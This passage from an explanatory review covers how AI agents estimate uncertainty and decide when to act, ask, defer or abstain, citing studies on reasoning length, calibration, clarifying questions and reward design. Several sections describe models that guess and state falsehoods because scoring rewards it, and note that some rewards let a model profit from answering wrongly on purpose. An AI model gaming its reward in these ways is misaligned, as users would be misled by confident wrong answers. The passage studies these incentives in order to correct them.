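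Despite these failures, confidence can still influence what models do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters abstained more often when its confidence was low, with an implicit threshold of 67.5%. The model also responded when researchers instructed it to use a particular threshold, but a one-point rise in confidence offset a rise of about 1.5 points in the threshold.

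### The length of the reasoning as a signal

An outside rule needs some measure of confidence, and the length of a reasoning model's output provides one without extra prompting. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to write more when their answer is wrong. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) count the tokens and send the question to a human if the count passes a cut-off. To defer 10% of questions, they set the cut-off at the length that 10% of past answers exceeded.

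Zellinger and Thomson tested this on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. Qwen3 235B got 2.8% wrong on its own, and deferring the 7.5% of questions with the longest reasoning reduced the error rate on the rest to below 1%. The model made 14 mistakes, and at least ten of them were among the 38 or so questions it handed over. At the cost ratio of 4 used above, catching ten mistakes would save 40 and deferring the questions would cost 38, so deferral is clearly worthwhile only when mistakes cost more than that. DeepSeek R1's error rate fell from 5.8% to about 3% when it deferred 20% of questions. Deferral did not help OpenAI's o3, and they suspect this is because of how OpenAI optimises its models' reasoning.

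Longer reasoning is associated with more errors because models that set their own reasoning length reason longest on the hardest questions. Forcing a model to reason for longer tends to improve its accuracy. Zellinger and Thomson compare the pattern to a hospital that gives its strongest drug to its sickest patients, where the drug would look harmful in a naive analysis.

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) found in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* that the length of a model's reasoning trace separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as its stated confidence did, with average AUROCs within 0.02 to 0.03 of each other. They tested six Qwen-derived reasoning models on ten datasets. The two signals overlapped only partly, and for the four larger models, adding them together beat either one alone in 110 of 120 comparisons. Devic and colleagues attribute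 much of the effect to words such as "maybe" and "wait", which mark points where the text could have gone several ways.

They attribute the signal to reasoning training, since it was weak in the models before that training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disagrees. On competition mathematics, length worked equally well in models with and without reasoning, and the best result came from Gemma 3 27B, which had no reasoning training. Althoubi instead attributes the difference to answer format. Length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, which made up much of Devic and colleagues' evidence. Zellinger and Thomson had therefore tested their system on the kind of question where length works best.

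Length is also a less reliable signal on some benchmarks than on others. In all eight of Althoubi's models, its AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220 between one mathematics benchmark and four others, usually a larger drop than for any other signal. Even within a benchmark, length is only a rough guide to whether a particular answer is right. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong answer was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, but the two distributions overlapped heavily. Longer reasoning can also go with higher scores. On a task of extracting causes and effects from real texts, *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the quarter of cases with its shortest reasoning and 0.58 on the quarter with its longest. The content of the reasoning may be a better signal. Across ten models, *What Characterizes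 Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that the share of steps belonging to abandoned lines of thought predicted correctness better than length did.

### The cost in delay

Long reasoning takes a long time to write, so the model passes a question to the human only after spending more time on it than on any question it answered itself. Qwen3 235B took an average of 126 seconds per question, and DeepSeek R1 took 90. The method is unusable for decisions that must be made faster. *System Switch* (2026) tested models playing the video game *Doom*, where a decision is due every half second, and its reasoning model wrote a median of 1,300 tokens per decision.

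To reduce the delay, Zellinger and Thomson put a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, in front of the reasoning model. Llama takes 12 seconds and gets 31% of the questions wrong, but its P(True) score helps predict which answers are right. Llama answers when the score is high, passes the question to the reasoning model when the score is middling, and sends it straight to the human when the score is low, which is the "fail fast" in the paper's title. When Llama handled half the questions without the reasoning model, the average delay fell by 26% for DeepSeek R1 and 28% for Qwen3, and average accuracy over a range of deferral rates fell by about 3%. When it handled 60% of them, the delay fell by 37% and 38%, and accuracy by 5% and 6%.

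When Llama handled half the questions, the savings were smaller than the 36% and 40% implied by the average times, because the questions Llama passes on are harder than average and take the reasoning model longer. Zellinger and Thomson call this *latency drag*. They assume that the human answers instantly and is never wrong, so none of these figures includes the time a person would need for a hard competition problem.

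If time is expensive, an agent may do better to ask before it has finished. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) adds the cost of the remaining work to the earlier rule for a fallible helper. The agent escalates when its confidence is below

q − c_l/c_w + (remaining steps × cost per step)/c_w.

In the earlier example, ten remaining steps with a penalty of 0.05 each would raise this threshold from 0.65 to 0.775, because asking now also avoids those penalties.

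Stopping a model's reasoning early can catch mistakes that further reasoning would hide. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) examined school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong. As the model kept reasoning, the tokens of its wrong answer became more probable, and its measured uncertainty fell below the threshold for passing the problem to a larger model. When the system cut the reasoning short, the uncertainty stayed high enough to trigger the handover.

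## Telling apart unclear instructions, missing knowledge and risky outcomes

The models in *Act or Escalate?* could only act or hand the case to a human. An agent at work usually has more options, and the best one depends on why it is unsure. Suppose a researcher runs programs, called jobs, on a shared computing cluster and tells an agent to "cancel my job". If the researcher has two jobs running, the agent should ask which one to cancel. If the agent doesn't know the cluster's command for cancelling, it should look the command up or consult an expert. If cancelling may destroy unsaved results, the agent can ask for the researcher's consent, choose a step it can reverse, or accept the risk.

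A single confidence number doesn't show these differences. To carry out the instruction, the agent has to pick the right job and issue the right command. If getting one right is independent of getting the other right, the agent's confidence is the product of the two probabilities. The table is based on the assumption that the researcher's answer makes clear which job to cancel and the manual makes clear which command to use.

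| | Right job | Right command | Confidence | After asking the researcher | After reading the manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar jobs | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar command | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The confidence is 0.45 in both cases, so any confidence threshold treats them alike, even though asking the researcher a question doubles the confidence in one case and barely changes it in the other. Handing the task to just any human doesn't solve this either, because the cluster's administrator knows the command but not which job the researcher meant.

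### Losses that nobody can rule out

If nobody knows whether the job has saved its results, the agent cannot remove the risk of losing them by asking, but it can still ask how much the loss would matter.

Suppose cancelling destroys unsaved results 20% of the time. Half of all researchers wouldn't mind, and for the other half the loss costs 40. Leaving an unwanted job running costs 3, pausing it costs 1.5 because it still takes up memory, and a question costs 1. The expected costs are:

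| | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Cancel at once | 0.2 × 0.5 × 40 = 4 |
| Leave the job running | 3 |
| Ask, and cancel only with consent | 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 |
| Pause the job | 1.5 |

Pausing has the lowest expected harm because the researcher can resume the job later. If the cluster doesn't allow pausing, the agent should ask. If the harm from losing the data were 10 instead of 40, cancelling at once would have an expected harm of 1, and the agent should accept the risk. The three systems described below address what the user wants and whether the agent can do it, but they don't calculate expected harm, so a designer who worries about lost data has to add that calculation separately.

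### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Statisticians have long divided uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) defines *epistemic* uncertainty as the part that comes from a lack of knowledge, which more information could reduce, and *aleatoric* uncertainty as the part that nothing could reduce. A weather forecaster who is sure that the chance of rain is 50% has only aleatoric uncertainty about the rain. One who puts the chance at 20% based on little data has epistemic uncertainty as well. The distinction matters to an agent that can look something up or ask before deciding, though the paper notes that it may not matter to one that is forced to decide.

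A common way to estimate the two parts is to compare several versions of a model:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each version + disagreement between versions

The first term on the right is the aleatoric uncertainty and the second is the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose ten versions of a model predict which of the researcher's two jobs to cancel. If every version gives each job 50%, the predictions agree and the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. If five versions give 100% to one job and five give 100% to the other, the average prediction is still 50–50, but the uncertainty is entirely epistemic.

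In *Position*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue that this pair of terms is too limited for agents that talk to users. They first show that researchers define the terms in conflicting ways. When only two opposite hypotheses remain, as with the five versions on each side, one school says epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum because the hypotheses disagree completely, while another says it is close to zero because so few hypotheses are left.

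Kirchhof and colleagues' second argument is that a doubt can change type during a conversation. However well the agent understands clusters, it can't tell from the words "cancel my job" which of two jobs the researcher means, so the doubt at first looks aleatoric. But the agent can ask, which makes the doubt reducible and therefore epistemic. Once the agent decides to stop asking, the remaining doubt becomes aleatoric again. Following earlier work in engineering, they conclude that whether a doubt is called epistemic or aleatoric mostly depends on whether somebody intends to reduce it.

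They propose a separate category, *underspecification uncertainty*, for what the user has left out. Either the task itself is unclear, or the task is clear but a detail is missing. For example, the release date of the first Harry Potter film depends on the country. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a well-known collection of Google queries are ambiguous in ways like this. For an unclear task, they write the probability of a response y to a request x as

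P(y | x) = Σ P(y | t) × P(t | x),

where the sum runs over the tasks t that the user may have in mind. (They use an integral, which also covers an infinite number of tasks.) More training can improve P(y | t), the agent's knowledge of how to do each task. It can't supply information that only the user has.

Kirchhof and colleagues still see uses for the old terms, such as choosing which examples to label next when training a model. They also accept that a plain number is better than a written explanation when another program has to apply a threshold.

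### A robot that acts, asks or learns

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* separates unclear instructions from actions that a robot can't yet perform. An earlier robot planner, KnowNo, relied on the robot being able to carry out any action the planner chose. The paper's system, UPS (uncertainty-aware policy steering), starts instead from movements that the robot's control program produces.

In one task, a robot arm puts a cup into one of two bins. UPS samples ten possible movements and uses a learned model of the world to predict what the cameras would show after each one. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describes the predicted outcomes. UPS merges identical descriptions, adds "none of the above", and has the vision-language model give each option a probability. Conformal prediction then turns these probabilities into a set of options.

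As in KnowNo, the robot acts if one option remains in the set and asks the user if several do. But if the set contains only "none of the above", a person takes the controls and corrects the robot, which later learns from the correction. A cluster agent built this way would predict the result of each command it could issue. It would ask the researcher if both jobs remained plausible ones to cancel, and call an expert if no command seemed likely to cancel anything.

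UPS also requires the conformal set to include every option that fits the instruction, whereas KnowNo's set needs only one acceptable action. UPS therefore bases the nonconformity score on the least probable acceptable option. With two acceptable bins, the score is at least 0.5, because two options can't both have more than half the probability. In the calibration data, nearly all such scores were between 0.5 and 0.7, so the model usually gave each acceptable option at least 30%.

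The model was badly calibrated when the researchers asked it for these probabilities directly. When they had it reason step by step first, it often treated nearly every instruction as ambiguous and asked for clarification. UPS instead has the model list what the user might mean, estimate the probability of each meaning, and then judge the options under each one. Suppose the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand, and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. A model prompted directly tends to favour that hole. If it first allows a 10% chance that the user is left-handed, it can give about 10% to "none of the above".

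The hardware tests used the cup task and a harder one in which the arm inserted a block into one of two holes. The table shows success rates in per cent, each based on 20 trials.

| | Cup, clear | Cup, ambiguous | Block, clear | Block, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control program alone | 35 | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| Uncalibrated choice among movements | 80 | 50 | 65 | 40 |
| UPS | 85 | 65 | 70 | 55 |
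| UPS after learning from corrections | 90 | 80 | 75 | 70 |

UPS gained most over the uncalibrated method on ambiguous instructions, where a question should help most. But a gain of 15 points is only three trials out of 20. The uncalibrated method also couldn't ask the user which bin or hole they meant, so part of the gain may come simply from being able to ask.

The amount of human help is better evidence for the separation. Averaged over trials, people had to step in on 6% of the steps in the cup task and 5% in the block task, with each question counted as one step. A method that called for help whenever several versions of the control program disagreed needed help on 16% and 26%. The versions can disagree about how to grasp a cup even when every grasp would work, so their disagreement doesn't show whether the robot needs help. When people watched the robot and stepped in whenever they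 saw fit, the figures were 10% and 6%, but somebody had to watch constantly.

The test set contained few tasks that the robot couldn't do. In the cup task, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* reports that for 5 of the 20 clear instructions, none of the sampled movements put the cup in the right place. The guarantee also assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are correct. If the world model wrongly predicts that a movement will work, UPS may carry it out with full confidence.

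### Questions about missing tool parameters

*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) separates *specification uncertainty*, which is about what the user wants, from uncertainty about what the model predicts. The paper's system, SAGE-Agent, works with software tools that take named parameters. For example, a tool for cancelling jobs might need a job number and a choice of whether to save the results first.

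In SAGE-Agent, the language model proposes one or more tool calls and marks any value it can't determine as unknown. SAGE-Agent gives each parameter a certainty of 1 if the model has filled it in, 1/n if it is unknown but has n possible values, and 0.0001 if it is unknown and has unlimited possible values. It multiplies these numbers to get the certainty of the call. If the researcher has two jobs and hasn't said which one they mean or whether to save the results, the certainty is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

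SAGE-Agent scores each possible question by its value of information, measured by the certainty of the best call instead of utility. Asking which job to cancel would raise the certainty from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of 1/4, while asking about the job and the saving together would raise it to 1, a gain of 3/4. The system subtracts 0.5 from a question's score for every earlier question about the same parameter, and it stops asking when the best remaining score is less than a tenth of the current certainty.

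The list of possible values also prevents some needless questions. If the researcher has only one job running, the job number has only one possible value, so the agent doesn't need to ask for it. But the formula gives all mistakes equal weight, so cancelling the wrong job counts the same as sending the confirmation to the wrong address. The agent therefore can't use the formula to identify which missing detail is dangerous.

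Suri and colleagues tested the system on requests in five areas, including travel booking and file management, with a language model playing the user. On ambiguous requests, SAGE-Agent running on GPT-4o got 59.7% of tool calls right and asked 1.39 questions per task. A simpler agent, which had the same information about the tools in its prompt but didn't do the calculation, got 55.7% right and asked 2.56 questions. If the spreads reported with these averages are standard deviations across tasks, the four-point gain could be chance, but the drop in questions is much too large to be. The calculation therefore mainly saves the user's time. SAGE-Agent still asked 1.08 questions per task when the request already contained everything it needed.

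Its main weakness is that the language model decides what to mark as unknown. If the model fills in a guessed job number, SAGE-Agent gives that parameter a certainty of 1 and asks nothing. Suri and colleagues note that language models often invent missing values. The calculation separates the two kinds of uncertainty only after the model has recognised that something is missing.

The researchers also used the certainty score in training, to increase the reward for calling a tool when certainty was high and for asking a question when certainty was low. They tested this on When2Call, which measures how well a model chooses between calling a tool, asking a question and declining. A small Qwen model improved from 36.5% to 65.2%, compared with 55.0% for the same training without the certainty score. These figures come from the model's written replies and the best of three training runs. When the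 researchers instead compared the probabilities the model gave each option, the certainty score didn't help. The model scored 35.9% with it and 38.4% without it.

### Two signals from one prompt

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) describes a method that uses only a prompt, so it needs no extra training or list of tool parameters. At each step the agent reports two numbers. Request uncertainty is 0 if the goal is fully specified, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 if critical details are missing. Action confidence is the agent's estimate of how likely its next action is to bring it closer to the goal. If request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask. The cluster agent should report high request uncertainty when there are two matching jobs, and low action confidence when a command is unfamiliar.

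Matsnev tested this in a simulated online shop and a simulated household, and removed details from half the tasks. A shopping request might lose its colour or material, and a household instruction might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete task, it received the full instruction and carried on. With two other methods, the agent reported a single confidence level, and with one of these it could also see its earlier confidence reports. Each method ran on five language models, with 100 tasks per test.

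The main measure was F1, which combines the share of questions that concerned incomplete tasks with the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asked a question. The table shows averages over the five models and a calculated row for an agent that always asks.

| | Shop: F1 | Shop: right decisions (%) | Household: F1 | Household: right decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence | 0.18 | 32 | 0.39 | 58 |
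| One confidence, kept in view | 0.21 | 29 | 0.50 | 63 |
| Two signals | 0.46 | 49 | 0.68 | 68 |
| Always asking | 0.67 | 50 | 0.67 | 50 |

Agents made better decisions in both tests when they reported two signals. In the household test, they told complete instructions from incomplete ones considerably better than chance. In the shop test, they did no better on average than an agent that always asks, although one model, GLM-4.7, made the right decision 72% of the time.

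The separation may not be the only cause of the improvement. The prompt for the two-signal method also tells the agent to be meticulous, has it consider whether a real user would accept any option, and requires it to ask a question when the threshold is exceeded. The other prompts only tell the agent to ask for clarification if the goal is ambiguous. A fairer comparison would give every method the same instructions about asking and change only the numbers the agent reports.

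Better decisions about when to ask also didn't lead to more completed tasks. In the shop, average success was 10.0% with a single confidence estimate that the agent didn't keep in view and 10.3% with two signals. In the household, it fell from 41.2% to 37.3%, mostly because one model, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, dropped from 54.0% to 22.9%. Matsnev found that the agents often spent much of their reasoning on whether the goal was complete and little on the task itself, and calls this *capability dilution*.

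The threshold also has to suit how the model uses the scale. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75 in the household setting, the share of incomplete tasks that GPT-5.1 asked about fell from 48% to 4%. The model apparently reported values near the middle of the scale even when it had detected that something was missing.

### Measuring the components separately

If the estimates for different sources of doubt rise and fall together, an agent can't use them to choose a response. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists the uncertainty of "heterogeneous entities" among four open problems for agents. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments on image classifiers and other models in which estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic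 ones did, and the epistemic estimates were about as good at predicting where human labellers would disagree. The estimates overlap partly because a lack of knowledge affects both. For example, an agent that has never used a cluster can't estimate how often cancelling a job loses data.

This is strong evidence against using a formula to split one model's uncertainty into different kinds. It applies less directly to UPS, which checks whether any available movement would work, and SAGE-Agent, which checks which parameters have no value. But both get this information from a language model, whose errors can still make one kind of doubt look like another.

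Matsnev's results on REAL, a set of tasks on simulated websites, allow a partial check of whether request uncertainty measures only missing details. Matsnev removed no details from these tasks, so a measure of missing details alone should predict failure poorly. With GPT-5.1, however, request uncertainty at the first step predicted failure about as well as average action confidence did. The AUROC was 0.095 for request uncertainty and 0.857 for action confidence. Matsnev's formula treats a higher number as a prediction of success, so an AUROC of 0.095 means that when a failed task is compared with a successful one, the failed task has the higher request uncertainty about nine times out of ten.

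By the same formula, many of the low AUROCs for request uncertainty in the shop and household show that it does predict failure, although Matsnev takes them as a sign that it isn't meant to. The pattern on REAL was weaker for two of the other four models and absent or reversed for the rest, and all five completed few tasks. Some of the original instructions may also have been unclear. A cleaner test would change one source of doubt at a time. For example, telling the cluster agent which job to cancel should lower its request uncertainty and leave its confidence in the command unchanged.

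Overlapping signals can still improve decisions if each adds information the others lack. *CLAIM* (2026) trains a model to decide when to ask by combining an entropy-based uncertainty measure with a language model's judgement of whether the request is ambiguous, and finds that neither is sufficient alone. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) studies when to interrupt an agent and give it guidance. Its method learns from a broad set of uncertainty signals and had the highest score in 11 of 12 settings. Methods that used only the step number and the model's token-level uncertainty gained at most one percentage point.

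Kirchhof and colleagues similarly suggest starting from the decision and choosing estimates that help with it, without labelling them aleatoric or epistemic. Rough estimates of each source of doubt are enough for the cluster agent. If asking a question and checking the manual take the same effort, it should ask whenever it is less sure of the job than of the command, so the estimates only need to rank the two correctly.

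## Training assistants to ask questions and to abstain

An agent can't choose between asking the user and checking a manual unless it first detects that information is missing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how often coding agents detect this. The results suggest that most of the agents needed different training, not just better prompts.

### Coding agents with incomplete issue reports

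The experiments used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issue reports from 12 Python projects. For each report, an agent has to change the project's code so that it passes a set of tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each report as a short summary, under instructions to convey the general problem but leave out the details needed to solve it. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the full report and a list of the files to change. It answered "I don't have that information" when they didn't contain the answer to a question.

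Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either a summary or a full report and used three prompts that encouraged questions more and more strongly. The summaries left out more code snippets and error messages than real users' incomplete reports do, so the gaps should have been easy to spot. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of summaries on which the agent failed to ask, and the second is the percentage of full reports on which it asked needlessly.

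| | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 / 8 | 42 / 10 | 18 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 / 0 | 9 / 24 | 10 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 / 0 | 90 / 2 | 66 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31 / 30 | 83 / 8 | 94 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 / 46 | 9 / 95 | 6 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Stronger encouragement to ask questions made Llama ask about almost every report, complete or not. It made DeepSeek ask less and had no effect on Qwen. Only the two Sonnet models distinguished summaries from full reports with much accuracy, and each did best with a different prompt. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures don't measure how often agents in late 2026 notice missing information.

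In a separate test, the prompt told the agent that the user was holding back useful details and required it to ask for them. Every model then solved more issues than it had from the summaries alone, with gains of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, while DeepSeek reached 59% and Llama 54%.

Those percentages can make the questions look more useful than they were, because they include issues the agent could have solved without asking. For example, an agent might solve 60 issues with full reports, 40 with summaries, and 50 with summaries and questions. It would solve 83% as many issues as it did with full reports, but asking questions would have recovered only 10 of the 20 issues it lost when it had only summaries.

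Asking more questions didn't reliably help. Qwen averaged about six per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, yet they got similar amounts of new information. The Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek and Qwen asked immediately, sometimes about details that were in the code, and some of DeepSeek's questions were too technical for the user to answer.

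### Why ordinary training discourages questions

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then adjust its behaviour (post-training). Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and those that earn more reward become more likely. The reward may come from people's preferences between replies or from an automatic check of the answer, and either kind can discourage the model from asking questions.

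Raters who compare replies usually see the conversation so far and two candidates for the next turn. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this leads raters to prefer a complete answer based on a guess about what the user meant. A clarifying question looks incomplete by comparison because it helps only after the user replies.

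Automatic checks usually give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If p is the chance that the model's best guess is right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Even guessing a stranger's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, which is more than abstaining earns. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring is a main reason why models keep stating plausible falsehoods after post-training.

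Some errors begin in pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has seen one once or never will often get it wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound applies to models that imitate the distribution of their training text. A system that answered only from a fixed list of facts and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no such errors. Post-training could move a model towards that behaviour, but developers judge the result largely by benchmarks that penalise it. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, Kalai and colleagues found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a fair answer containing falsehoods.

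### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold t to the instructions for each question, together with a penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. Answering is then better than abstaining when

p − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L / (1 + L).

For the model to answer only when p is above t, the two thresholds must be equal. Setting t = L / (1 + L) and solving for L gives

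L = t / (1 − t).

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. This is Chow's rule in a different form. At a threshold of 0.75, abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer and a wrong answer scores 4 points less, the same 1:4 ratio as in the example of the deleted branches.

Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the confidence threshold because no single value suits every use. Without a stated threshold, the grader's choice of penalty can determine whether a cautious model or a bold one scores higher. Stating it allows one model to be best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. They also want the penalty added to the benchmarks developers already compete on, since a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore.

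A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tests how scoring affects a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. On 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, this reduced errors for all four models tested but also reduced accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer judging by accuracy alone would have dropped the safeguard. When the question included a scoring rule equivalent to a 1-point penalty, the safeguard raised all four models' scores, including Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55.

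The models also abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by always abstaining. Changing the instructions therefore isn't enough, which fits the earlier results on models that ignored stated penalties. The incentive has to affect how developers train and select models.

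Nobody in these experiments retrained a model under the new scoring, so it is still uncertain how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks. OpenAI has also released a model, GPT-5-mini, that gives up some accuracy for fewer errors. In the same paper's tests under ordinary scoring, it answered 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, its average score would be −0.56 and GPT-5-mini's −0.05.

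### Calibration before and after post-training

Post-training can also damage the confidence estimates that an agent would need to decide when to ask. The best-known example is GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions OpenAI plotted before and after post-training in its 2023 report on the model (Kalai and colleagues reprint both plots). The probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the letters A to D closely matched how often those answers were right before post-training, but no longer did after reinforcement learning.

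Pretraining encourages this match through its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. If a model systematically assigned too much probability to some group of texts, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss, so training tends to remove the error. Reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers has no term that penalises this error. Calibration also suffers under other training methods and in other companies' models. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compares several versions of a model and reports the worst calibration after direct preference optimisation, a common way to train on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Further fine-tuning aimed at calibration gave the lowest calibration error.

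GPT-4 is an older model, and its plots show token probabilities rather than stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured the stated confidence of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training it to answer questions with a right-or-wrong reward. On the questions it was trained for, its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and its expected calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. Despite the lower calibration error, its AUROC after training was only 0.50, which means its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would have the same calibration error and AUROC, since its calibration error would equal its error rate of 37%. On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed and the calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

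### Preference labels based on later turns

Zhang, Knox and Choi deal with the raters' short view by continuing the conversation before anyone judges it. Their method works as follows:

1. The model produces several first replies to a request, some of them direct answers and some clarifying questions.
2. Simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, reply to each question.
3. The model gives each user a final answer.
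4. Each first reply is scored by the share of users who end up with the answer they expected.

Training then makes the model more likely to give replies with higher scores. If a direct answer and a question tie, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions.

In the earlier example of the first Harry Potter film's release date, one simulated user might want the British date and another the American one. A direct answer can satisfy only one user, so it scores 0.5. Asking which country the user means scores 1 if the model knows both dates. For a film with the same release date everywhere, both replies score 1 and the direct answer is preferred.

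The tie rule does little to prevent over-asking, because it gives almost no weight to the user's time. The experiments also simulate one user for each recorded answer, so a rare meaning counts as much as a common one. If 95 of 100 people wanted the British date, asking would still score 1 and answering directly 0.5, although 95 people would have to answer a question they didn't need. A developer could correct this by weighting the simulated users by how common their meaning is and subtracting a penalty for asking. With a penalty of 0.1, answering directly would score 0.95 and asking 0.9.

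Zhang, Knox and Choi trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions from Google searches. They used a small trained simulator for the preference labels and GPT-4 for the final test, to avoid teaching the models the habits of one simulator. They measured how well the models' answers matched those the simulated users expected. The new labels improved this score by 4% to 5% over ordinary preference labels, and also improved the models' decisions about whether to ask by 3%. These gains are modest, and they come from a setting where one good question is enough, whereas a coding task may be missing several details that depend on one another.

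### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues trained the model to give a number with each answer and changed the reward so that an honest number pays best. If q is the stated confidence and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = outcome − (q − outcome)².

The second term is the Brier score for a single answer. Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The average penalty is then

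p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

The expected penalty has slope 2(q − p) with respect to the stated probability q, so it is lowest when q equals the true probability p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, compared with 0.40 for stating certainty and 0.45 for stating 0.5.

Under this reward, the model also cannot gain by choosing a worse answer whose chance of being right is easier to state. When q = p, the average penalty is p(1 − p) and the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. The best strategy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

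Not every scoring rule that rewards honestly stated confidence has this second property. With a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, so the model would score higher by being wrong on purpose. Rewards based only on calibration have the same problem. The Brier penalty avoids it here because it never exceeds 1, the reward for a right answer.

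The table compares this reward with the ordinary one after training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

| | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, right-or-wrong reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
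| HotpotQA, with Brier score | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets, right-or-wrong reward | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other datasets, with Brier score | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier term improved both calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward itself. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

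On unfamiliar questions, however, the average gap of 0.21 between the model's confidence and its accuracy is too large to set a precise threshold. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted one another. On mathematics, a separate classifier trained to spot the ordinary model's mistakes had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the model trained with the new reward. Briefly fine-tuning on worked examples before the reinforcement learning closed the AUROC gap but reduced average accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

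This reward doesn't teach the model to abstain. A guess earns p² on average, so even one with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01, more than an abstention that earns nothing. A separate step has to compare the stated probability with a threshold to decide whether to answer.

### Fine-tuning on refusals

A more direct method is to train the model to say "I don't know". The developer asks the model questions with known answers and records which ones it gets right. The developer then fine-tunes the model to give the right answer to those questions and to say "I don't know" to the rest.

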